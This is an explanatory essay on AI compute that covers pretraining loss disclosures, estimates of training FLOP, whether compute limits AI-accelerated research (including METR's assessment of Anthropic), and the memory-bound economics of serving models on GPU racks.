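In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published data that outsiders had been trying to guess. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), released the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5 and proposed loss as a shared measure for safety limits. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is the loss.) Twelve days later, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, responded with Anthropic's own record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but opposed using it alone as a limit.

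Kaplan also wrote in the post that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, with many taking considerably less. The total includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification by Anthropic reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). California and New York both use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold in their laws on frontier AI, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure.

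This seems to conflict with the usual account of how training compute has grown. Fivefold growth a year from GPT-3's 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020 would give about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026, some fifty times Anthropic's figure. Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI's trend follows the largest training runs in the industry, while Anthropic's figure describes most of its own releases. Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. But Kaplan also wrote that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high.

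Outsiders have to work backwards from clues such as price. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, for example, took Mythos's roughly fivefold higher price as a sign that the model was about five times larger. Vladimir Nesov, who had estimated 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, explained in a reply to backslashN how such a figure can go wrong. Nesov had inferred 650 billion active parameters from prices and likely profit margins, on the assumption that serving chips reach 60% to 70% of their limits, and had allowed 120 training tokens per parameter. Nesov now thinks that 40%, 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter are more plausible. In the formula C = 6ND, the two sets of assumptions give:

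- Old: 6 × (650 × 10^9) × (78 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP
- New: 6 × (450 × 10^9) × (27 × 10^12) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The error in model size affects the estimate twice, because a larger model is also trained on more data. Moderate mistakes in a few assumptions therefore produce a fourfold overestimate.

If outside estimates exaggerate the growth of compute at the frontier, they also understate algorithmic progress. Fivefold growth in compute and a sixfold gain in efficiency imply that effective compute grows 30-fold a year. But a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2026 used 317 times as much compute as GPT-3, which is growth of only 2.6-fold a year. If the 30-fold total is about right, efficiency must have grown more than elevenfold a year, and compute's share falls to 28%. This calculation is rough because the total rests partly on doubtful compute estimates, but it agrees with the rumours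 Davidson mentions of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies.

The loss records help show where the improvement came from. The table lists pretraining loss alongside scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Each company measured loss on its own data, so losses can be compared only within a company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
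| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The score rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in loss. OpenAI had added large-scale reinforcement learning, whose effects pretraining loss does not measure. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss indicates roughly the least it can do, but not the most.

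In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured progress among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss. Their capability scores rose 52% as fast as the best scores among all open-weight reasoning models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Roughly half of the progress in open-weight reasoning models therefore came from outside pretraining, though closed models may differ.

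### The sudden fall in loss

Pretraining itself then seems to have sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had tested 13 models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the training method stays the same, scaling laws predict a slowdown. If fivefold annual growth in compute had produced the earlier rate, compute alone would have had to grow about 78,000-fold a year (5^7) to produce the later one.

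More compute on the same methods therefore can't be the explanation unless the earlier slope was abnormally shallow. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that it was. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used the larger clusters it had built in the meantime. Consistent with this, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except for a dip with the larger GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz also lists doubts about the measurement. The test set is small, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o, which alters the loss per token unless someone corrects for it.

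Anthropic's record gives some support to gw's reading, because its progress sped up much less than OpenAI's. By the figures that 机器之心 lists, Claude's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or 0.020 a year. By November it had fallen to 0.237 in a released model, a rate of 0.022 a year since April, and to 0.225 in an unreleased one, a rate of 0.043. The rate at most roughly doubled. A large general improvement in methods should have sped up Anthropic's progress more too, so much of the sevenfold change at OpenAI was probably recovery from its own stall.

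Capability scores did not accelerate to match OpenAI's loss either. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which could keep benchmark scores from tracking loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

Anthropic's capability scores, unlike its losses, rise clearly faster from late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. The assessors had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. In *nostalgebraist's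 Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation, that Anthropic may simply have reached large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled about a year later. Each company sped up once, by a similar factor, and nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's speed-up. The public scores are compatible with both explanations.

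Compute remains important even if algorithms supply most of the growth in effective compute. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it to run experiments, generate synthetic data and do reinforcement learning. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) bases its forecast on the assumption that algorithmic progress depends partly on investment in compute. In such a model, slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress, so the logarithmic shares understate how much progress would be lost.

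## Whether research itself is limited by compute

Researchers find better algorithms mostly by running experiments. They change part of the network, the training procedure or the data, train a model, and compare it with one trained without the change. Each trial uses compute, so algorithmic progress also depends on chips. A company with 10^26 FLOP for experiments could run one trial that uses all of it, or a thousand trials of 10^23 FLOP each.

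This exploratory work takes most of the compute that AI companies buy for research and development (R&D). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' R&D compute bills with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. Final runs took 9.6% of the about $5 billion that OpenAI spent in 2024. At two much smaller Chinese companies, they took 22.6% of $141 million (MiniMax) and 12.3% of $216 million (Z.ai). The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

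The estimates for the final runs are rough. Denain and Wu converted FLOP into dollars using assumed utilisation and rental prices, and a single video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's total. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs, so the final runs' share of operations is probably higher than their share of spending.

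### Replacing experiments with thought

Suppose AI systems took over researchers' work while the number of chips stayed fixed. Research labour might grow a hundredfold, but the compute available for experiments would not. The effect on progress would depend on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use 2^σ times as much compute per researcher. The standard formula with a constant σ is

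Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

Y is research output, K is compute for experiments, L is research labour, and a is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. Set a = 0.5, start with K and L at 1, and raise L to 100:

- If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and Y = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100) = 1.98.
- If σ = 2, then ρ = 0.5 and Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)^2 = 30.25.

In the first case, more labour can only shrink the term 0.5/100 towards zero. The compute term stays at 0.5, so output can never exceed twice its starting level, whereas in the second case it can grow without limit.

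| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

Labour and compute are called complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, K^a × L^(1−a). The maximum speed-up also depends on a, the weight on compute. With σ = 0.5 the maximum is 1/a, so a weight of 0.2 would allow a fivefold speed-up, compared with twofold for a weight of 0.5.

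In a software intelligence explosion, unlike a one-off speed-up, AI would improve its own algorithms faster and faster without new chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the conditions under which this would happen. In their model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at a rate proportional to A^φ × Y^λ. The exponent φ reflects whether past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, which raises L.

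If σ is above 1, growth is explosive when φ + λ exceeds 1, which earlier research suggests is possible. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of experiments caps Y, and growth is explosive only if φ alone exceeds 1. But if φ exceeded 1, a constant number of human researchers would also have produced an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated headcount, wages, the rental price of compute and the amount of research compute. They then measured how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to staff. They estimated σ at 2.58, which suggests that labour and compute are strong substitutes.

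Their second version counts experiments instead of operations. An experiment may be informative only if it is reasonably large compared with the model it is meant to improve, so they divided research compute by training compute, which gave σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements. With a = 0.5, a hundredfold rise in labour would speed research up 35-fold under the first estimate and not at all under the second.

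The two versions disagree because the price of an operation fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose. Over the decade, companies shifted their research spending from staff towards compute. If compute is measured in operations, it got cheaper relative to staff, and the shift is consistent with compute being able to replace staff. If it is measured in frontier-sized experiments, its price rose faster than wages, and the shift is consistent with companies being unable to do without it.

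The data are too weak to choose between these readings. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Denain and Wu's later figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final runs. A wrong ratio would distort σ only if the true ratio changed over time.

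The constant ratio is a particular problem for the second estimate because it holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant by assumption. Training compute then appears on both sides of the fitted equation, so relative prices are left to explain only headcount. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

The first estimate is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 in data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when the price of compute is calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 indicates complements, although 0.89 is too close to 1 to be clearly below it.

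More recent work has mostly assumed a value for σ or avoided the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, models how AI labour replaces human labour but leaves out experiment compute, on the grounds that it could be a strong complement to research labour.

### Whether small experiments are enough

Ege Erdil, who helped refit the Chinchilla scaling law, has argued that experiments and research labour are complements, so automated researchers would soon run short of experiments. In a November 2026 debate with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

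The case for a compute bottleneck is stronger if important discoveries show their value only in large models. James Tillman and Tom Davidson's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (Forethought, 2026) gives the Transformer and mixtures of experts as examples. Davidson illustrates the problem with invented figures for mixtures of experts, in which a researcher limited to trials of 10^20 FLOP would see a 10% gain instead of a fourfold one, and might well dismiss it as noise.

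Researchers can look for a trend across several small trials instead of judging a method by one. Hoffmann and colleagues did this for the split between model size and data, and their result held for Chinchilla at nearly 200 times the compute of their largest fixed-budget experiments. But Kaplan and colleagues had also extrapolated from small models, and their answer was wrong. Better experimental design could have fixed their learning-rate schedule with little extra compute, but only larger trials could have shown how the trend bends.

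If a trial at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, the same chips can test a thousand times as many ideas. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, this one-time increase in useful experiments leaves σ unchanged, so compute still limits what extra labour can achieve, though at a higher level. The limit would keep rising only if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating from small trials.

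Extra labour can also give researchers more time to discard weak ideas by reasoning, stop failing runs early and learn more from each result. They can also reduce the idle time that Denain and Wu describe. But utilisation can't exceed 100%, so if it is now 20%, better engineering could make the same chips do at most five times as much work.

AI systems that do research also need chips to run on, and the chips they use are unavailable for experiments. This demand for chips is growing quickly. The value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

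### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about a company already using AI heavily in its research is METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to a news summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

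The main public measurement is the growth of scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR settled on "around twice", but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

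METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. It also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

Anthropic redacted much of the information that would help settle the dispute over compute, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

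### More labour or more experiments

If overall progress becomes twice as fast, this implies that research has sped up by more than that. Effective compute grows through both training compute and better algorithms, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If training compute normally accounts for 47% of the growth and keeps its usual pace, algorithms must improve 2.9 times as fast to double the total. If it accounts for 28%, they must improve 2.4 times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, similarly estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

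Cotra then assumes that σ is 1 and that labour and experiment compute have equal weight. Output therefore grows with the square root of labour, and a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also become harder to find as research speeds up, so Cotra roughly guesses that the speed-up would at present require ten times as much labour.

Reports from inside Anthropic vary around that number. Cotra cites informal staff estimates of about 12 times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The median employee estimated a fourfold rise in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions a survey with a fourfold result, asking how Anthropic worded the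 question and how long people spent answering.

If σ were 0.5, the weights were equal, and experiment compute had kept growing as before, no amount of extra labour could have made algorithms improve 2.4 times as fast. The acceleration is therefore evidence against a tight compute bottleneck, unless Anthropic also increased its experiment compute faster than before.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the company's research compute probably grew along with its researchers' productivity. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to buy compute in proportion. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs triple, progress triples, and compute accounts for 45% of the gain on a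 logarithmic scale. Of the 80% that METR attributes to AI, only 44 percentage points would then come from AI labour.

Spending data loosely fit this account. Anthropic's quarterly compute spending rose from around $3 billion at the start of 2026 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and its *Data Insights*. That is much faster than its longer-run growth of fourfold a year. But the total includes serving customers, whose demand was also growing rapidly, and the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30%. Tadepalli infers the growth in experiment compute from the company's incentives, not from direct measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute, which could supply the missing figures.

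How credit is divided between labour and compute matters for any forecast in which chips are scarce. Under Tadepalli's formula, tripling labour without extra compute speeds up research 1.8-fold instead of threefold. Anthropic's experience comes from a period when it could buy far more compute each quarter, and Epoch AI expects such growth to become harder once the leading developers use most of the world's supply.

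## Why running a model is limited by memory as well as arithmetic

Experiments compete with inference for chips. Inference takes 2 floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, compared with 6 in training. But a chip generating text also spends much of its time fetching data from memory, which FLOP counts don't include. Serving capacity is the number of tokens per second that a set of chips can generate at an acceptable speed for each user. It therefore depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips.

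### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. The prompt's tokens are all known in advance, so the chip can stack them into one matrix and multiply each layer's weights by all of them together. In the second, called decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 sequential passes through the network.

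The two stages share a store of intermediate results called the KV cache. At each layer, attention turns every token into a "key" and a "value", which are lists of numbers. To process a new token, the model compares a third list, the token's "query", with the keys of all earlier tokens. It then averages the earlier tokens' values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query more closely, and passes the result on. In nearly all language models, tokens attend only to earlier text, so later text can't change a token's key or value, and the chip can calculate them once and keep them.

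Prefill stores the prompt's keys and values in the cache. Each decode step then reads the whole cache and adds one entry. Without the cache, the model would reprocess the entire text for every new token. With a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, it would process about 8.5 million tokens instead of 9,000.

### Operations per byte

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a calculation performs for each byte it moves between memory and the arithmetic units. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, move 3.35 trillion bytes per second to or from its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory stacked beside the chip. It can therefore perform 295 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. Arithmetic units sit idle when a calculation's intensity is below 295, and some memory bandwidth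 goes unused when it is above that.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) turns this into a simple rule:

time = max(operations / FLOP/s, bytes / memory bandwidth)

The rule uses the larger of the two times, not their sum, because a chip can load the next layer's weights while still calculating with the current ones.

When a model with 16-bit weights generates a token for a single user, each weight takes up 2 bytes and needs 2 operations. The intensity is therefore 1 operation per byte, and the H100 can use only about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity. In prefill with a 1,000-token prompt, the chip fetches each weight once and uses it for all 1,000 tokens. The intensity rises to about 1,000, so arithmetic becomes the limit.

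Batching brings some of this advantage to decode. The chip handles many users' requests in the same pass, so it fetches each weight once and applies it to one token from every user. If weights were the only data to read, an H100 serving 295 users would spend equal time on arithmetic and on reading memory. But each user's text has its own KV cache, which the chip must read separately.

### A trillion-parameter model on one rack

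Epoch AI applied the rule to Kimi K2.6, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model has 1 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. The hardware is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, linked closely enough to work as one machine. Together, the chips can perform 720 × 10^15 4-bit operations per second and read memory at 576 TB/s. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. B is the number of users in a batch.

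In prefill, the weights require 2 × 32 billion operations per token. For one prompt, that takes

8,000 × (64 × 10^9) / (720 × 10^15) ≈ 0.71 milliseconds (ms).

Attention runs at 8 bits, and so at half the speed, and adds about 0.36 ms, for a total of 1.07 ms per user. A 4-bit weight occupies half a byte, so the full set occupies 500 GB, and reading it takes

500 GB / 576 TB/s ≈ 0.87 ms,

however many users there are. Even a single prompt therefore keeps the arithmetic units busy for longer than the memory, and with ten users the arithmetic takes twelve times as long as the reading.

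In decode, by contrast, reading memory takes longer than the arithmetic. The chips read the 500 GB again for each of the 1,000 steps, which takes 868 ms in all. Each token needs only a few of the experts, but a batch of about a hundred users needs nearly all of them. The chips also read each user's cache. For every token, Kimi stores 576 8-bit numbers at each of its 61 layers, according to the cloud company GMI Cloud. That is 35 KB per token, or about 300 MB at the average length of 8,500 tokens. Reading the cache 1,000 times takes 0.52 ms per user, while the arithmetic takes only 0.29 ms, so memory is the limit for any number of users.

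Kimi keeps its caches far smaller by storing a compressed summary of the keys and values instead of the full versions, a design called multi-head latent attention. Calculating directly with the summary takes three to four times as much arithmetic for attention in decode, but this adds little time when the arithmetic units would otherwise be waiting for data from memory.

Prefill leaves the memory idle and decode leaves the arithmetic idle, so operators overlap the two. In chunked prefill, the chips work through pieces of the next users' prompts while they write answers for the current ones. The time for a batch is then the larger of two totals:

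- arithmetic: 1.07B + 0.29B = 1.36B ms
- data movement: 869 + 0.52B ms

| Users in the batch | Time for the batch | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 400 | 1.08 s | 371,000 | 930 |
| 1,030 | 1.40 s | 733,000 | 710 |
| 2,000 | 2.72 s | 735,000 | 370 |

Going from 100 users to 400 makes each answer only 17% slower and more than triples the rack's output, because the 869 ms spent reading weights hardly depends on the number of users. At about 1,030 users, memory reads and arithmetic take the same time. Beyond that point arithmetic is the limit, so a larger batch makes everyone wait longer and adds almost no output. Epoch AI puts this point at about 870 users because it uses 0.5 ms for the arithmetic of decode, although it also gives the 0.3 ms that its formula yields.

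Longer prompts shift the crossover substantially. When prompts grow from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens, the prefill arithmetic for the weights roughly triples, but the arithmetic for attention grows about tenfold, because about three times as many tokens each attend to about three times as much text. The formulas above put the crossover at about 180 users, while Epoch AI gives 130. The rack's maximum output falls by almost four-fifths, to 157,000 tokens per second.

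### Guessing several tokens ahead

Decode is slow because a large model can't start on a token until it has generated the previous one. Speculative decoding partly gets around this. A small, fast draft model predicts the next few tokens. The large model then checks them all in one pass, as it would process a prompt, and keeps those before the first one it rejects. The text is as good as if the large model had generated every token itself, but a single reading of its weights can now produce several tokens.

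The draft model has to be small and good at predicting what the large one will write. The serving company Baseten found no suitable smaller model in the Kimi family, so it trained a draft model of around a billion parameters for Kimi K2.5. Other developers add prediction layers to the main model instead.

Epoch AI estimates that good implementations of speculative decoding triple decode throughput for a given batch size. Prefill gets no faster, so the overall gain is 1.6- to 2-fold. In the Kimi example, making a third as many passes would cut the time spent reading weights from 868 to 289 ms, and the rack would reach its arithmetic limit at about 240 users instead of 1,030. The limit itself would stay the same or fall slightly, because checking wrong guesses also uses arithmetic. Speculative decoding therefore helps most when batches are small, which is also when users get the fastest answers.

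### What real racks achieve

These calculations assume perfect hardware. To correct them, Epoch AI used 111 test runs from InferenceX, a public collection of benchmarks run by SemiAnalysis. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design as K2.6. The uncorrected formulas overestimated speed fivefold on average. Epoch AI then fitted three corrections to both the wait for the first token and the time per token after it. In the fit, the chips achieved 65% of their peak arithmetic rate and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, and each step took an extra 5 ms regardless of batch size.

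The low bandwidth figure includes time that chips spend exchanging results, which the formulas leave out. The fixed delay of 5 ms covers communication delays, scheduling work on the chip and uneven use of the experts. This delay affects each user's speed more than either efficiency figure does. With 100 users and no speculative decoding, reading weights and caches at 30% of peak takes about 3.1 ms per step, and the fixed delay brings this to 8.1 ms. Each user then gets about 120 tokens per second, rather than the 1,090 in the table.

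The corrections matter less for the maximum output of a full rack, which falls from about 610,000 to 400,000 tokens per second. That is close to 65%, as one would expect where arithmetic is the limit. Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 racks of the newer GB300 by the end of 2025. These two products, both from its Blackwell generation, made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity by FLOP/s. If every one of them served Kimi K2.6 at no less than 35 tokens per second for each user, Epoch AI estimates, they could write:

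- 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts
- 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts
- 500 million with 128,000-token prompts

That is between 150,000 and 7 million tokens per month for each person on earth. Making prompts 16 times longer cuts the output by a factor of 40, so an estimate of the world's serving capacity means little without a prompt length.

The upper figure may be several times too high. The largest Kimi tests behind the corrections used far fewer chips than a full rack. SemiAnalysis has since measured 8,980 tokens per second per chip on GB200 racks, with each user receiving 64 tokens per second. The 8,980 includes both tokens read and tokens written. With 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, each chip writes about 1,000 tokens per second and each rack about 72,000, less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate. Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI's estimate uses a minimum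 of 35 tokens per second per user, which allows larger batches than 64 does.

Generating text faster for each user also raises the cost per token. In SemiAnalysis's measurements, as each user's rate rises from 64 to 141 tokens per second, a GB200's total throughput falls from 8,980 to 733, and the cost per million tokens rises from $0.06 to $0.70. Text that arrives 2.2 times as fast thus costs about twelve times as much. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) uses the same tradeoff to explain the "fast modes" that some AI companies sell at higher prices. These modes need only smaller batches, not special hardware, and smaller batches spread the same hourly cost over fewer tokens.

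Large batches also lengthen the wait before an answer begins. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a November test of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell. With five requests at once, the system generated 804 tokens per second, or 161 for each user, and 90% of answers began within 0.2 seconds. With 1,536 requests, it generated 48,929 tokens per second, but each user got only 32, and 90% of answers began within 9.2 seconds. Engineers therefore also measure goodput, the number of requests completed per second within set limits on the wait for an answer to begin and the wait between tokens. As load increases, goodput can fall while total throughput is still rising.

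### Long sessions with agents

AI agents put a different load on the hardware than people do. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many models, reports in *State of AI 2026* (2026) that the average request from an agent in October 2026 contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person. Agents averaged 112 turns per conversation, compared with 6 for people. At each turn, an agent typically sends back its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of its earlier actions, so most of the input is text the model has already processed.

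If the earlier KV cache is still available, the model needs to prefill only the new part of the prompt. Epoch AI's world estimate is based on single-turn requests, in which the model processes the whole prompt from scratch. For a 128,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, its formulas give about 100 ms of prefill arithmetic per user on the GB200 rack and 8 ms for reading the cache during the answer, so arithmetic is the limit. If only 2,000 of the prompt tokens are new, the arithmetic for prefill and decoding together falls to about 5 ms while reading the cache still takes 8 ms, so memory becomes the limit. The estimate of 500 million tokens per second is therefore probably too low for agents whose caches are kept between turns.

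Prices reflect these differences in cost. OpenRouter reports that, on its platform, an average uncached input token costs nearly 8 times as much as a cached one, and an average output token costs 28 times as much as a cached input token. An output token therefore costs about 3.5 times as much as an uncached input token. The averages cover many models with different profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to hardware costs.

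Keeping caches available takes a lot of memory. The cache for a 128,000-token session with Kimi K2.6 occupies 4.5 GB even when compressed, and it continues to take up that space while the agent waits for a program to finish. When HBM fills up, operators can delete caches and recalculate them later, or move them to ordinary memory or flash drives, which are cheaper but slower. SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations require such moves, which must be efficient to be worthwhile.

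The storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius measured the effect on a machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips. It served 512 coding sessions at a time for eight hours, using recordings of real agents' work as input. According to Nexithon Technologies, when the machine had only HBM, 60% of its prefill work was reprocessing text it had already processed. Adding shared flash storage for caches raised output per chip 3.7-fold, and the share of successful requests whose answer began within five seconds rose from 44% to 97%, though the chips' FLOP/s hadn't changed. WEKA sells this kind of storage. The gain over a typical installation may also be smaller, because the comparison machine had no second level of memory.

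### Why FLOP/s misjudges serving capacity

Comparing chips by FLOP/s can greatly understate how much faster newer ones run a model. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory. Kimi K2.6's weights take up 500 GB, which leaves room for about 31 sessions of 128,000 tokens, or 4 per chip. A GB200 rack has 72 chips and 13.4 TB of memory. With the same weights loaded, it has room for nearly 2,900 sessions, or 40 per chip. When their memory is full, both systems take about 23 to 24 ms to read all of it, which they must do to write one token for each session. A GB200 in a rack therefore writes about ten times as many tokens per second as an H100, although its peak 8-bit FLOP/s are only 2.5 times as high. Most of this advantage comes from the larger memory of each chip. Eight GB200s would have room for about 27 sessions per chip, and sharing one copy of the weights among 72 chips raises that to 40.

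In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, which adds memory and communication between chips to the usual comparison of FLOP/s (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). According to Nexithon Technologies, the index rates a GB300 at roughly 25 times an H100 for agents' work, compared with 2.5 times by 8-bit FLOP/s. A rack of 72 GB300s would thus count as 180 H100s by FLOP/s and about 1,800 by the index. The index also rates each chip in that rack at about 1.9 times a B300, which uses the same silicon but is linked in groups of eight.

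These ratios come from modelled workloads and would not hold for every use. A small model that left most of an H100's memory free would gain much less from a rack. The benefit of larger groups also depends on how fast users want the model to respond. In SemiAnalysis' tests of Kimi, when each user received 64 tokens per second, a GB200 in a rack of 72 had 2.4 times the throughput of a B200 in a group of eight. At 103 tokens per second, the B200 had 3% higher throughput.

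In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates from the index and chip sales that the world's chip capacity for agents' work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. On average, each unit of FLOP/s could therefore serve about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. Epoch AI's simpler model from May estimated that serving capacity grew 3.4-fold a year. It assumed that this growth would eventually match the slower of two trends, compute growing 3.4-fold a year and memory bandwidth growing 4.1-fold. Neither trend accounts for the number of sessions that fit in memory or the number of chips that share a copy of the weights. Both numbers increased as racks of 72 chips with larger memories replaced groups of eight.

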